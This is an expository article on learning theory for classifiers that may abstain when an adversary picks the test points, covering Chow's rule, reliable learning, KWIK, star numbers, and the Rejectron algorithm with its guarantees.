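# Learning with the option to abstain when an adversary chooses the test points

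## Background: adversarial test points and abstention

Selective classification, also called classification with abstention or with a reject option, studies classifiers that are allowed to decline to answer. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, and most of learning theory judges it on inputs that resemble the ones it learned from. In the work described here, an adversary instead chooses some or all of the inputs to make the classifier fail, although every input still has one correct answer.

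Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give two cases where this matters. Spammers keep varying explicit images until some slip past a detector. And a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss the abnormalities of COVID-19, because its training data contained none. The second case involves no attacker, but the difficulty is much the same, because the test inputs come from a different source than the training inputs.

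### Points, labels and a class of functions

In binary classification, an unknown target function f gives each input point x a label f(x), which is 0 or 1. The learner receives labeled points as training data and has to label new points, called test points. The usual assumption is that the data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that all training and test points are drawn independently from the same fixed probability distribution.

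If f could be any function, the training labels would carry no information about other points, so the theory gives the learner a class of functions to choose from. The realizable setting also assumes that the target f belongs to this class. The obvious method is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which chooses a function in the class with the fewest errors on the training data. In the realizable setting, the chosen function makes no training errors, since f itself makes none.

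The class of threshold functions on the numbers from 0 to 1 illustrates most of the definitions. The function with threshold a labels x as 1 if x ≥ a and as 0 otherwise. Suppose the target has a = 0.37 and the training points are 0.12, 0.31, 0.45 and 0.80, with labels 0, 0, 1 and 1. The functions with 0.31 < a ≤ 0.45 fit these labels and form the *version space*, the set of functions in the class that agree with all labels taken into account so far. ERM may return any function in the version space.

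Every function in the version space labels 0.20 as 0 and 0.90 as 1. The functions disagree on 0.40, which the threshold 0.35 labels 1 and the threshold 0.44 labels 0. The *disagreement region* is the set of points on which at least two functions in the version space differ, here the gap between 0.31 and 0.45. ERM can make mistakes only in this region, because the function it chooses and the target are both in the version space.

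A class of functions *shatters* a set of points if its functions can give those points every combination of labels. Thresholds shatter the single point 0.5, since the threshold 0.2 gives it label 1 and the threshold 0.8 gives it label 0. They cannot shatter any pair of points, because no threshold gives label 1 to the smaller point and 0 to the larger. The *VC dimension*, written d and named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how rich a class is by the size of the largest set it shatters. It is 1 for thresholds, 2 for intervals on a line, and 3 for straight lines that divide a plane. On i.i.d. data, a finite d is enough for learning, and the number of mistakes that ERM makes typically scales with d, as Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) recall in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*.

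For thresholds, the reason is simple. Suppose the points arrive one at a time and the learner sees each true label after it answers. It can err on the t-th point only if that point falls in the disagreement region left by the t − 1 points before it. Among the first t points, at most two lie in the disagreement region left by the others, namely the largest point with label 0 and the smallest with label 1. (In the example, removing 0.31 widens the gap to 0.12–0.45, which contains 0.31. Removing 0.80 leaves the gap at 0.31–0.45, which does not contain 0.80.) Every order of arrival is equally likely, so the chance that one of those two points came last is at most 2/t. Summing over 1,000 rounds gives an expected total of at most about 15 mistakes, whatever the distribution.

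That argument used only the fact that all orders are equally likely, not the distribution itself. This property, called *exchangeability*, is a weaker assumption than i.i.d. data, and some recent results need nothing stronger. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) points out that in one of its settings the adversary may even choose the ordinary points, as long as they arrive in random order. Exchangeability is most useful when the adversary is *oblivious*, meaning that it fixes its own points in advance. An *adaptive* adversary reacts to the learner and to the ordinary points that have already arrived, so swapping two ordinary points could change what the adversary does afterwards.

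### An adversary near the boundary

Now an adversary chooses the test points for the same learner, which has the same four training points. *Online Learning*, lecture notes by Sutherland and Hu (2025), describes a strategy in which the adversary always submits the midpoint of the gap and makes the true label the opposite of the learner's answer.

The gap runs from 0.31 to 0.45, so the adversary submits the midpoint, 0.38. Suppose the learner answers 1. The adversary reveals the label 0, and the gap shrinks to 0.38–0.45. The next point is 0.415. The learner answers 0, the label is 1, and the gap shrinks to 0.38–0.415. The next point is 0.3975, and the adversary can continue this way for as long as the stream lasts, because each round halves the gap without closing it. After ten rounds the gap is about 0.00014 wide and the learner has made ten mistakes, yet some threshold still fits every label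 revealed so far.

The adversary seems to choose the target (no longer 0.37) as it goes along, but making it commit to one beforehand barely helps the learner. The adversary can draw a threshold uniformly at random from the gap, keep it fixed, and submit the midpoint of the remaining gap in each round. Each label is then a fair coin flip to the learner, which makes 500 mistakes on average over 1,000 rounds, compared with about 15 on ordinary data.

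The *Littlestone dimension* measures this worst case. It is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary bound to true labels can force on any deterministic learner. For thresholds on a grid of n points, it is log₂ n rounded down, which is 19 for a million points. In *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, Daga and Ramu (2026) extend this older result to intervals. For thresholds on all real numbers from 0 to 1, the dimension is infinite.

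So one of the simplest classes, with VC dimension 1, is easy to learn when the points are random but impossible to learn when an adversary chooses them. The settings discussed below fall between these two extremes.

### What the adversary may change

Research on adversarial inputs covers at least three different powers, and a defence against one of them may be useless against another.

Most of the literature concerns small perturbations, where the attacker slightly alters an ordinary input. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, mentions noise in a photograph that no human eye would notice, and small stickers on traffic signs that fool a self-driving car. The correct label stays the same, since a stop sign with a sticker is still a stop sign. It is less clear how often real attackers limit themselves to such changes. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018),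 in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. Spammers compose their images from scratch, malware authors rewrite their code in any way that keeps it working, and a thief with a stolen phone will hold up anything that unlocks it.

Here the adversary has the wider power to submit any point, near the ordinary data or far from it, but the target function still determines the label. This restriction is usually called *clean labels*. Yu and Blanchard (2026) call such corruptions "mild" in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* because they affect the point but not how points are labelled. The restriction is quite realistic for some applications. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that under US law the image alone determines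 whether an explicit image is illegal, so a spammer can choose the image but not its label. The assumption would fail if the law changed between training and testing.

An adversary with the third power falsifies labels, for instance by reporting spam as legitimate mail so that a filter trains on the false label. The realizable assumption then breaks down, because there may no longer be a function in the class that fits the data.

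An attacker who can choose arbitrary test points needs little effort to make a classifier fail. If a fixed classifier is wrong on one ordinary input in a thousand, an attacker can try ordinary inputs until one fails, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average, and then submit that input 10,000 times. The error rate on that batch is 100%, although the classifier's accuracy on ordinary data has not changed. Goldwasser and colleagues use this *repeated-error attack* to explain why no accuracy short of perfection on ordinary data can protect a classifier that has to answer every input. Finding the first error can also take far fewer than 1,000 attempts. Gilmer and colleagues attacked what was then the strongest defence against small perturbations of handwritten digits by drawing a line at a random angle across the image, and the median number of tries before an error was six.

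If the learner sees the true label after each answer, the adversary gains nothing by repeating a point, because the learner can remember it. The adversary instead needs new points that are just as hard, and the midpoint strategy can generate them indefinitely.

### Declining to answer

A *selective classifier* consists of a classifier h and a set S of points. It outputs h(x) when x is in S and abstains otherwise. With the four training points above, h could be the threshold 0.45 and S could be everything outside the gap between 0.31 and 0.45. Depending on the application, after an abstention a doctor reads the scan, a moderator looks at the image, or the driver takes the wheel.

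Two numbers measure success. Call a point *clean* if the adversary neither inserted nor altered it, and call a point that the adversary placed among the clean ones an *injection*. Over T test points, then,

- mistakes = the number of points, clean or adversarial, on which the learner gives a wrong label;
- false abstentions = the number of clean points on which the learner abstains.

Abstentions on adversarial points appear in neither count. This asymmetry is the central choice of the whole model, and it deserves a defence.

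Mistakes must count on every point, including those the adversary inserts. Explicit images that get past a detector are often designed to do so, and a measure that excused errors on them would ignore the failure that matters. Abstentions on inserted points, however, must carry no penalty. Suppose the adversary inserts T/2 points by the midpoint strategy. The learner can guess their labels and be wrong about half the time, or it can abstain. If each abstention carried even a small fixed penalty, as in the older model that Yu and Blanchard compare with their own, the learner's loss would grow in proportion to the number of insertions whatever it did. Without that penalty, the learner can avoid this loss by abstaining.

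Blanchard and colleagues give an example that fits this way of counting errors and abstentions almost exactly. A processor can guess which branch a program will take and start work on it early, or it can wait until the condition resolves. A wrong guess wastes work on any input. Waiting on an ordinary input forfeits a speed-up, so it makes sense to penalize it, but waiting on an adversarial input leaves the processor no slower than one that never guesses.

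This setting fits applications less well when a person has to handle every abstention. Many strange inputs could then overwhelm the reviewers without increasing either count, and the guarantees in this field don't account for that workload.

The learner also does not find out which points were clean. It sees its mistakes once the labels arrive, but it cannot tell whether a point it abstained on was clean or injected. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) describes the resulting tension: abstaining is penalized on clean points but not on injected ones, and the learner has to choose without knowing which kind it faces.

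The problem is easier in *transductive learning*, where the learner sees the unlabelled test points before it must answer. For thresholds, this greatly reduces the number of mistakes even without abstention, provided the learner still sees each label after answering. Thresholds can label a thousand known points in at most 1,001 ways. If the learner always gives the label that most of the remaining labellings assign, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most nine mistakes. *Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2024) reports a similar drop for halfspaces, which split space with a flat boundary, from a number of mistakes proportional to T to one of order log T.

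Goldwasser and colleagues give their learner the whole batch of test points without labels. The learner can then detect suspicious patterns that no single point would show, such as the same input submitted 10,000 times. Goel and colleagues object that in many applications nobody has the entire test set in advance. They instead study streams, where the learner must answer or abstain on each point as it arrives.

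With either kind of access, a guarantee must bound both mistakes and false abstentions, because a trivial learner can avoid either one entirely. In a stream of 1,000 points, suppose 600 are clean and 400 are inserted by the midpoint strategy. A learner that always answers has no false abstentions, but the adversary can force it to make 400 mistakes on the inserted points alone. A learner that never answers makes no mistakes, but it has 600 false abstentions and is useless on the clean data it was built for. For a guarantee to be useful on a long stream, both counts have to grow more slowly than T.

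## Learners that answer only when certain, 1957 to 2016

### Chow's rule

The earliest work on abstention concerned machines that read printed characters. A smudged 4 can look like a 9, and in 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out when such a machine should abstain. Chow returned to the question at IBM in 1970. Agrawala (1977) reprints both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

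Suppose a correct answer carries no penalty, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and an abstention carries a fixed penalty t between 0 and 1. If the most likely label for an input has probability m, answering with that label has an expected penalty of 1 − m. *Chow's rule* is to abstain when 1 − m is greater than t. No other rule with the same error rate abstains less often. With two labels, m is always at least 1/2, so the rule never abstains when t is above 1/2.

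One of Chow's examples has two equally common classes, A and B. Measurements from A are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those from B between 0.5 and 2.5. The classes overlap between 0.5 and 1, where 3/8 of all inputs fall. A is twice as likely as B there, so guessing A is wrong a third of the time. If t is above 1/3, the machine answers everywhere and errs on 1/8 of all inputs. If t is below 1/3, it abstains on the whole overlap and never errs, so it abstains three times for each error it avoids.

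Chow also proved that the error rate never exceeds t. This bound applies to the average over inputs from the same source as before, and using the rule requires knowing the probabilities for that source. Chow conceded that these are usually hard to estimate realistically. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

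An adversary can do much more damage than estimation errors. At t = 0.4, the machine in the example answers A throughout the overlap. If an adversary submits only B's from the overlap, the machine is wrong every time, even though its estimated probabilities were exactly right for ordinary inputs.

Inputs unlike anything in the training data cause a different failure. Suppose the two classes follow bell curves with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1. Chow's rule then abstains only in a band around the midpoint, 0. An input of 10 is very unlikely under either class, but it is so much more likely under the class with mean 1 that the rule calculates a chance of error of about two in a billion, and answers. The rule measures only how ambiguous an input is between the known classes, so it can't detect that an input belongs to neither.

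The 1957 paper also sketches an "error-free system", which answers only when exactly one character could have produced the measurement. Such a system needs to know which measurements each character can produce, but not how probable they are.

### No mistakes at all

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, set a similar requirement for a learner that starts from examples. Their learner outputs a program that answers yes, no or "I don't know". The learner is *reliable* if the program never gives a wrong yes or no. It is *useful* if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training examples, the program answers "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the same distribution.

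They wanted to teach complicated concepts in stages. Their example is the definition of a dependent in US tax law, which combines simpler concepts such as "under 19 or in college". An error in one of these would carry over into the concepts built on it, so the learner must identify which of its earlier conclusions are reliable. At each stage it keeps every candidate formula that fits the examples, and gives an answer only where all of them agree. The true formula is always among the candidates, so a unanimous answer is correct.

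In the wiki page *Reliable prediction*, jessicat (2016) wants the same property for safety reasons. The example is a powerful system that predicts how people would answer yes-or-no questions. In a high-stakes setting, one wrong prediction could be catastrophic, so the system should flag any prediction that might be unreliable.

In the terms introduced earlier, the learner answers outside the disagreement region of its version space and abstains inside it. No learner that never errs can abstain less. If x is in the disagreement region, two functions that both fit the training data give x different labels, and either could be the target. Whichever label the learner chose, it would be wrong for one of them. This *disagreement-based learner* has gone by several names, and *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) lists "perfect selective classification" and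 "confident learning" among those for the general approach. (Reliable agnostic learning, a later variant, drops the realizable assumption.)

If the labels are clean, the learner makes no errors, even when an adversary chooses every test point. The only uncertainty is how often it abstains on ordinary points.

For a finite class, a short calculation bounds the number of training examples needed. If there are K candidates and each one that survives training is wrong on at most a fraction ε/K of ordinary points, the survivors can disagree on at most a fraction ε of those points. About (K/ε) ln(K/δ) examples are enough to ensure this with probability at least 1 − δ, or about 18,400 for K = 100, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. The same reasoning gives about 184 examples for ERM, which has to find only one good function.

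Infinite classes can be much harder to learn. According to Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2019), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, Jyrki Kivinen proved in 1990 that reliable and useful learning of rectangles takes exponentially many examples even under the uniform distribution. *Problems in Computational Learning Theory* (Kivinen, 1992) states that no finite number of examples is enough if the distribution can be anything. By the early 1990s most researchers had abandoned the model.

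For example, suppose the target is the square in the plane with opposite corners (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and half of all ordinary points fall on the segment from (0.6, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.6), where every point has label 0. For any point (x, y) on the segment, the rectangle with opposite corners (0, 0) and (x, y) contains the whole target but no other point of the segment, because every other point lies further right or higher up. So even a thousand points from the segment, all with label 0, don't rule out label 1 for a new point on it. If the points are spread continuously along the segment, a learner that never errs has to abstain on essentially half of all ordinary points, no matter how many examples it has seen.

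### The star number

The points on that segment form what Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang called a star in work published in 2015. A set of points is a *star* around a function f in the class if, for each point in the set, some function in the class differs from f on that point and agrees with f on all the others. The *star number* s is the size of the largest star in the class, and it is infinite if stars can be arbitrarily large.

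If s is finite, the disagreement-based learner rarely abstains on points from the training distribution, by much the same exchangeability argument that bounded the mistakes on thresholds. The n training points and the new point are drawn from the same distribution, so each of the n + 1 points is equally likely to be the new one. The learner abstains on the new point only if some function fits all n training labels and gets the new point wrong. The points on which the learner would abstain if they were the new one therefore form a star around the target, so there are at most s of them. The chance of an abstention is then at most s/(n + 1).

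A large star also forces the learner to abstain. If the ordinary points are spread evenly over a star of a million points around the target, 1,000 examples determine the labels of at most 1,000 of those million points, so the learner abstains on at least 99.9% of ordinary points.

For thresholds, s = 2. As in the earlier count of mistakes, only the largest point with label 0 and the smallest with label 1 matter, because moving the threshold past any other point also relabels one of these two. A star therefore has at most two points. For example, 0.31 and 0.45 form a star around the threshold 0.37, since moving the threshold to 0.30 relabels only the first and moving it to 0.46 relabels only the second. After 999 training examples, the learner abstains on at most 0.2% of ordinary points in expectation. It also makes no mistakes on any test points, so for thresholds the disagreement-based learner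 is already enough against an adversary who chooses the test set.

Intervals have VC dimension 2, only one more than thresholds, but their star number is infinite. For any number of points, there is an interval f that misses them all. A short enough interval around any one of them labels that point 1 and leaves the others at 0, so the whole set is a star.

How often the learner abstains depends on the target interval. Once the training data include a point with label 1, the learner is uncertain only near the two ends of the interval. If the interval contains 1% of ordinary points, 1,000 examples will almost certainly include one of them, and the learner then abstains on less than half a percent of ordinary points on average. But if the interval contains only one ordinary point in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that all 1,000 examples have label 0. The learner must then abstain on every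 point it has not already seen, while ERM could answer 0 everywhere and be wrong on only one ordinary point in 10,000.

Halfspaces also require many examples in high dimensions. If all the training points have label 1, a learner that never errs can be sure of a new point's label only when the point lies in their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them. For points spread evenly through a ball, the hull misses a shell near the surface, where most of the volume lies in high dimensions. Hopkins and colleagues show that the number of examples needed for an abstention rate of ε grows as (1/ε)^((d+1)/2), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the dimension. In nine dimensions, halving the abstention rate takes about 32 times as many examples, whereas halving the error rate of an ordinary learner takes about twice as many. Hopkins and colleagues avoid most of this growth by letting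 the learner also ask which of two points lies further towards the positive side, but that requires someone who can answer and a reasonably well-behaved distribution.

### "Knows what it knows"

Training and test points can also be interleaved. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, wanted guarantees for agents whose own actions affect which examples they see next. In their example, an agent crosses a network many times, and each link's cost is a fixed weighted sum of three known features. After crossing links with features (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0), at costs of 3 and 1, the agent can deduce by subtraction that (0, 1, 1) costs 2, but it can't deduce the cost of (0, 0, 1). A standard regression would guess that cost, and a natural guess keeps the agent forever on a route that costs 13 when another costs 12. An agent that recognizes that it doesn't know the cost will try the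 link and find the cheaper route.

In the "knows what it knows" (KWIK) model, an adversary chooses every input. The learner either answers or says "I don't know", and it sees the label only if it says "I don't know". A single wrong answer makes the whole run a failure, so the goal is to say "I don't know" as few times as possible without ever answering wrongly.

For a finite class H and noise-free labels, the disagreement-based learner works here too. After each "don't know", it sees a label that eliminates at least one function, so it can answer "don't know" at most |H| − 1 times. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar that has n regular customers. One of them, the troublemaker, starts a fight whenever present, unless another, the peacemaker, is also there. A learner that memorized the outcome for each group of customers might need 2ⁿ "don't know" answers, which is over a million for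 20 customers. The disagreement-based learner needs at most 379, because there are only 380 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker.

Insisting on no mistakes can be absurdly expensive. Suppose that exactly one of a million possible inputs has label 1. A learner that always answers 0 until it is wrong makes one mistake in total. A KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" 999,999 times. In 2010, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, therefore allowed the learner up to k mistakes, and showed that it then needs at most

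(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1))

"don't know" answers. Their learner sees the true label after every round.

When one mistake is allowed (k = 1), the learner counts how many functions in the version space give the new point each label. If the smaller group has fewer than √|H| functions, it outputs the larger group's label. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know". Each "I don't know" before the first mistake eliminates at least √|H| functions, so there are at most √|H| such answers. A mistake means that the smaller group was right, which leaves fewer than √|H| functions. The learner then predicts a label only when all the remaining functions agree, which adds at most √|H| "I don't know" answers. If more mistakes are allowed, the same argument repeats with a new cutoff after each one.

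For a class of a million functions, the bound on "don't know" answers falls from 999,999 when no mistakes are allowed to 2,000 with one mistake, 300 with two and 60 with five. This is a very good trade when a few mistakes are tolerable, but the general algorithm must track every function in the class, so it soon becomes too slow as the class grows. Sayedi and colleagues give faster methods for some particular classes.

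The bounds still depend on the size of the class, and an adversary can force abstentions that grow with it. For thresholds on a grid, it can submit the grid points in order from one end, so that each label eliminates only one function. With a million functions, a learner that never errs then has to abstain 999,999 times. Allowing mistakes doesn't solve the problem if the threshold can be any real number, because every round under the midpoint strategy ends in a mistake or an abstention. A learner allowed ten mistakes in 1,000 rounds must therefore abstain at least 990 times. Goel and colleagues object that the bounds in both models can be as large as the domain, which may be infinite. Both models penalize the learner for abstaining on points that the adversary chose, while a count of false abstentions would not. The disagreement-based learner needs a separate analysis on a stream with injections.

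### Intervals in 2020

According to Goldwasser and colleagues, no guarantee for arbitrary test points existed before 2020, even for intervals. Suppose that all 1,000 training points have label 0, and that the learner must fix its selective classifier before it sees any test points. If it answers 0 on some point x outside the training data, it may be wrong, because the target may be a tiny interval around x. The learner is then open to the repeated-error attack. To be safe, it would have to abstain on everything except its training points. It would therefore abstain on practically every clean test point. A larger training set does not help, because the interval can always be shorter.

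Labelled training data therefore cannot solve the problem alone, and the learner also needs some information about the test points.

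## Seeing the test points in advance: Rejectron, 2020

Goldwasser and colleagues let the learner see the whole test set, without labels, before it decides which points to answer. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works for every class of finite VC dimension, including intervals. Its guarantee holds even if the adversary knows the target function and the learner's code. Blanchard and colleagues call this the offline analogue of the setting where test points arrive one at a time.

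### The order of moves

The model has four steps.

1. The learner receives n labelled training points from a distribution P and uses ERM to fit a classifier h to them.
2. Another n points, the *true test points*, come from the same distribution.
3. The adversary replaces as many of the true test points as it likes with whatever points it likes.
4. The learner sees the resulting n test points, without labels, and chooses the set S on which it will answer.

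The adversary chooses the test set knowing P, the target f, the training points, h, the true test points and the learner's code. It has to choose before S exists, but that hardly limits it, because Rejectron is deterministic. The adversary can work out which S each possible test set would produce and pick the test set it likes best.

The adversary can't add points after the learner has chosen S. One of the reviewers for NeurIPS, which published the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, thought this was unrealistic, because an attacker with access to h would presumably also have access to S and would pick points from inside it. The objection is right about a learner that chooses S once and then keeps accepting new inputs, since the attacker can use the repeated-error attack on any point in S that h gets wrong. To stay protected, the learner has to treat the new inputs as a new test set and choose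 S again, so the guarantee against this adversary covers one batch at a time.

The model counts mistakes on the n test points that the learner receives. It counts abstentions on the n true test points, including those that the adversary replaced before the learner could see them. This abstention count is at least the number of false abstentions, because every clean point in the test set is also a true test point. Adding the number of replaced points gives an upper limit on all abstentions. Suppose that n is 1,000, the adversary replaces 300 points, and 20 of the true test points lie outside S. Then at most 20 abstentions are false, and there are at most 320 in all, because any others must fall on replaced points.

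### Why the learner needs both abstention and the test points

Without abstention, no learner can guarantee few mistakes on arbitrary test points, even when the target is a threshold function. Suppose every training point is 0.2, with label 0. The threshold could be 0.5 or 0.95, so the label of 0.9 could be 1 or 0. An adversary can fill the test set with copies of 0.9, and whichever label the learner predicts, one of these thresholds makes it wrong on every copy. Seeing the test set in advance doesn't help here, because the copies have no labels.

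The option to abstain isn't enough either if the learner can't see the test points, because a learner for intervals would have to abstain almost everywhere when all its training points have label 0. If it sees the test set, it can count the test points in each gap between neighbouring training points. If a gap holds only a few, answering 0 there can cause only a few mistakes, whatever the target is. If it holds many, they almost certainly don't all come from P, and the learner can abstain on the gap without rejecting many points that do.

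Montasser notes that when training and test points come from one distribution, ERM is already nearly optimal, and seeing the unlabelled test points in advance does not improve the worst case. Seeing them becomes valuable when they may come from a source other than the training distribution.

One way to use the test points is to train a second classifier to tell them from training points, and to abstain on whatever it confidently identifies as a test point. Goldwasser and colleagues use a version of this in their experiment on handwritten letters, but it gives no general guarantee. In their example with halfspaces, the adversary places a dense cluster of test points close to training points with label 0. No straight line separates the cluster from the training data, so a second halfspace would not detect it, even though the whole cluster could have label 1.

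### PQ learning

Rejectron also has a guarantee for a milder situation, in which nobody reacts to h. The test points then come from a fixed distribution Q, which can differ from P in any way. A learner *PQ-learns* a class if, for every P, every Q and every target in the class, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the training and test samples:

(chance of abstaining on a new point from P) + (chance of a mistake on a new point from Q) ≤ ε.

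The full definition also requires the learner to run in polynomial time and the number of samples to grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

Abstentions are counted on P, even though the learner is tested on Q, because no learner can guarantee few abstentions on Q. In the threshold example, P gives only the point 0.2 and Q only the point 0.9, so the learner must either abstain on all of Q or risk being wrong on all of it. But the learner can control how often it abstains on the kind of point it was trained on, which is what the abstention rate on P measures.

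A bound for P still implies something about Q, depending on how far apart the two distributions are. The *total variation distance* |P − Q| is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same points. It also has a more concrete meaning: one can draw a point from Q by drawing a point from P and then changing it with probability |P − Q|. If the final point lies outside S, then either the original point was already outside S or it was changed. Therefore

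abstention rate on Q ≤ abstention rate on P + |P − Q|.

For instance, if 90% of Q comes from P and the adversary chooses the rest, the distance is at most 0.1. A learner that abstains on 2% of P then abstains on at most 12% of Q.

This bound can be far too pessimistic. Suppose a classifier of edible mushrooms learns from 100 equally common species, and the test data contain ten equally common species, of which nine are familiar and one is new. The distance is 0.91, mainly because 91 familiar species are missing from the test data. But a learner that never abstains on the 100 familiar species can abstain only on the new one, which makes up 10% of the test data. A second bound handles such cases by covering only the points that are at most Λ times as likely under Q as under P. The chance that a point from Q is one of these and lies outside S is at most Λ times the abstention rate on P. The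 nine familiar species are ten times as likely under Q as under P, and the abstention rate on P is zero, so the bound for them is also zero.

If the learner knew P and Q exactly, it could abstain on every point that is more than 1/ε times as likely under Q as under P. It would then abstain on less than a fraction ε of P, and its error rate on Q would be at most 1/ε times the error rate of h on P. With ε = 0.05 and a classifier that is wrong on 0.25% of P, it would abstain on at most 5% of P and be wrong on at most 5% of Q. But the learner has only samples, which give too little information about the ratio of Q to P. If there are a million possible inputs, a few hundred points from P and a few hundred from Q will probably have none in common, whether P and Q are the same uniform distribution or cover separate halves of the inputs. The sample size needed to tell these cases apart grows with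 the square root of the number of possible inputs, which makes it far too large for images. Rejectron needs much less information because it compares the samples only on sets where two functions in the class disagree.

PQ learning does not directly limit mistakes on P. To limit them too, the learner can add an equal number of unlabelled points from P to its unlabelled sample from Q and run on this mixture with half the tolerance. For example, if its abstention rate on P and its error rate on the mixture add up to at most 1%, then its abstention rate on P and its error rates on P and Q add up to at most 2%. The same method works for several test distributions at once.

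Two of the NeurIPS reviewers doubted that the definition fits practical needs. One pointed out that the learner may abstain on a large part of Q. The other argued that a developer who knows the training data are unrepresentative, and can collect samples of what is missing, should label those samples. These concerns are most serious when Q contains people whom the training data underrepresent, because a learner can meet the definition while abstaining on nearly all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more diverse data in such cases, and they say that nobody should use PQ learning to classify gender from photographs.

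### The algorithm

Like the disagreement-based learner, Rejectron looks for disagreements among functions that fit the training data, but it acts only on disagreements with h that affect many of the test points it has been given.

It starts by fitting h to the training data with ERM, and lets S contain all points. It then repeats the following round.

1. Find a function c in the class that agrees with h on all training points and differs from h on as many as possible of the test points still in S.
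2. If c differs from h on at most εn of those test points, stop and return h and S.
3. Otherwise, remove from S every point on which c and h differ, whether or not it is in the test set, and begin the next round.

For example, suppose the class consists of intervals, all 1,000 training points have label 0, and ERM returns the function that equals 0 everywhere. The learner receives 1,000 test points and uses ε = 0.05. One gap between neighbouring training points holds 80 test points, another holds 30, and every other gap holds fewer than 30.

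An interval that fits the training data can't contain a training point, so it has to lie inside a single gap. In the first round, the best choice for c covers the 80 test points. These are 8% of the test set, which is more than 5%, so the learner abstains on that interval. In the second round, the best choice covers the 30 test points. These are only 3%, so Rejectron stops and answers 0 on them and on the remaining 890.

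The target may be an interval that covers the 30 points. The learner then makes 30 mistakes, which is within its tolerance. It can't make more, because the target fits inside one gap and every other gap where the learner answers contains fewer test points. If it had also answered 0 in the first gap, it would have risked 80 mistakes.

Abstaining on the first gap loses very few clean points. The chance that a given gap contains at least k clean points is about 1 in 2ᵏ, so the chance that it contains 80 or more is about 1 in 2⁸⁰. Nearly all the points in the first gap must therefore be injections. If the adversary had left the test set alone, every gap would almost certainly have held far fewer than 50 points, and the learner would have answered everywhere.

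### Using ERM for the search

The first step of each round searches the entire class for a function with two properties, while ERM can only look for a function with few errors on labelled data. Rejectron combines the two properties into a single score:

s(c) = (fraction of the n test points that are in S and on which c differs from h) − Λ · (fraction of the training points on which c differs from h).

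The weight Λ is n + 1. If c differs from h on even one training point, it loses (n + 1)/n, which is more than the first term can ever add, so its score is negative. The score of h itself is 0. The function with the highest score therefore always agrees with h on all training points. (Noisy labels call for a smaller weight.)

To find that function, Rejectron runs ERM on an artificial dataset. The dataset contains n + 1 copies of each training point, with h's label, and one copy of each test point still in S, with the opposite of h's label. On this dataset, c makes n + 1 errors for each training point on which it differs from h, and one error for each test point in S on which it agrees with h. Its total number of errors is therefore the number of test points in S minus n · s(c), so the function with the fewest errors has the highest score.

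In the first round of the interval example, h makes 1,000 errors on the artificial data, because every test point is labeled the opposite of what h predicts. The interval around the 80 points makes 920 errors, and the one around the 30 points makes 970. Any interval that contains a training point makes at least 1,001 errors. ERM therefore returns the interval around the 80 points, or another that covers the same points.

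The artificial dataset has up to 1,002,000 entries when n is 1,000, but most are copies, so an ERM method that accepts weights needs only 2,000 weighted entries. Rejectron is efficient whenever ERM is, although exact ERM is too slow for many classes.

There are also fewer than 1/ε completed rounds, because each one removes more than εn test points from S and no test point can be removed twice. At ε = 0.05, that is at most 19 rounds. The learner stores h and the functions it found, and it answers on a new point if they all agree there. It therefore never has to list the points in S, which may be infinite.

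### Why the guarantee holds

The proof treats mistakes and abstentions separately. For mistakes, it relies on the target f being in the class, which means Rejectron could have chosen f in any round. Both f and h fit the training data, so the second term of f's score is zero. Its score is then the fraction of test points in S on which f and h differ, which is the learner's mistake rate. When Rejectron stops, no function has a score above ε, so the mistake rate is at most ε. The learner doesn't need to find f for this to hold. The bound on mistakes uses no probability and applies to every test set the adversary could choose.

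Each function c agrees with h on every training point, so Rejectron never abstains on a training point. The true test points come from the same distribution as the training points, so S is unlikely to contain all the training points but leave out many of the true test points.

To calculate how strange, imagine drawing 2n points from P and then splitting them at random into n training points and n true test points. Take a fixed set S that leaves out s of the 2n points. The chance that all s of them end up among the true test points is

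n/(2n) · (n − 1)/(2n − 1) · … ≤ 2⁻ˢ.

For s = 20, this is less than one in a million.

But S is not fixed in advance. The algorithm chooses it after seeing the data, and the adversary influences the choice. The proof therefore considers every S that could possibly result. If T is the number of completed rounds, S depends on T + 1 functions, namely h and one function from each round. By Sauer's lemma, a standard result about VC dimension, a class of VC dimension d can label 2n points in at most about (2n)ᵈ ways. The T + 1 functions together can therefore divide the 2n points into those inside S and those outside it in at most (2n)^(d(T+1)) ways. For each of these, the chance that S contains all the training points but leaves out at least k true test points is at most 2⁻ᵏ. The chance that this happens for any of them is at most

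(2n)^(d(T+1)) · 2⁻ᵏ,

which equals δ when k = d(T + 1) log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ). Since T + 1 is at most 2/ε, it follows that with probability at least 1 − δ

fraction of true test points outside S ≤ (1/n) · [(2d/ε) · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)].

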